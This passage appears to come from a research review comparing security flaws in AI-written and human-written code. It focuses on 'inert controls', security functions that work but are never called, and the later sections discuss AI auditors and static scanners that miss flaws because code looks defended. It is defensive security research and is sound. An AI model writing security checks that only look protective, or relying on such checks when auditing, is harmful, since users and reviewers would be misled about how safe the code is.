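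Several studies from 2026 compare AI-written code with human-written code on other measures, with conflicting results. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined public pull requests from five coding agents and from people working in repositories that agents also contributed to. Kraishan searched for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but that figure comes from only 241 pull requests, which were typically several times larger than the rest.

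*SWE-chat* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In code from real sessions with coding agents, a scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 in commits by people alone. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that this dataset is thin. Half of its 205 repositories have eight recorded sessions or fewer, and 57% have no AI-authored commits.

In the largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), AI models wrote their own versions of existing human-written functions from descriptions of them. Across 787,562 pairs, the AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, they had fewer high-severity memory errors than the human versions. The language and the type of flaw seem to matter as much as who wrote the code.

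These comparisons can't settle the question about inert controls, because Kraishan searched only the added lines and Improta and colleagues examined one function at a time. Both searches would miss the flaw in DryRun's rate limiter, which works correctly but is never called by the rest of the program.

Two other studies compare AI-written and human-written code for defects of every kind. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug that someone later fixed. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. These results are mildly reassuring about AI-written code in general, but offer little reassurance about inert controls,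 which developers seldom notice and so seldom fix or revert.

Inert controls may plausibly be more common in AI-written code than in human-written code. An agent can produce a professional-looking security function in seconds, and if the user judges the result by whether the features work, nobody has a reason to check that anything calls the function. Half of the applications in Deng and colleagues' collection went from first to last commit in under nine days, which leaves little time for review. But people also forget to apply a check everywhere, and an agent with good instructions can go through hundreds of addresses, a task people find tedious. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could have people and agents build the same application, list every control in the results, and attack each one.

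### Newer models and AI auditors

Any rate would also go out of date quickly. DryRun tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and other studies from the same year already cover Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some flaws seem to be getting rarer. Tenzai found no exploitable injection flaws of the two classic kinds, and Xint expected many but found few. Injection still made up 17% of the vulnerabilities in the live applications Deng and colleagues studied, perhaps because agents used older models to write some of these applications or users kept changing them.

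*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive versions of models and found no model family in which security had caught up with functionality. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote better and safer code than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the gap between functionality and security was almost the same. The study doesn't separate missing controls from inert ones, and progress on one type of flaw doesn't guarantee progress on others, so the trend for inert controls is unknown.

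The auditors in several of these studies were also AI systems, and an auditor that reads code may see a check and conclude that the path is safe. Deng and colleagues guarded against this by probing live sites and having people confirm every finding. At their request, two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier results and found nothing new, but with a sample of 20 the method could still be missing up to about 15%. Claude also audited applications that Claude Code had written, although a model from another company audited them as well.

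Tools that only read code did worse. Ong and Vikati's static scanners found nothing in any of the 12 applications, including those that accepted forbidden uploads. Yu and colleagues found that conventional static analysis missed 40% of the code that their exploits broke. They warn that an evaluation based on such analysis alone would favour code that "merely contains defensive patterns". Counts of inert controls that rely on reading code are therefore probably too low, for both human-written and AI-written code.
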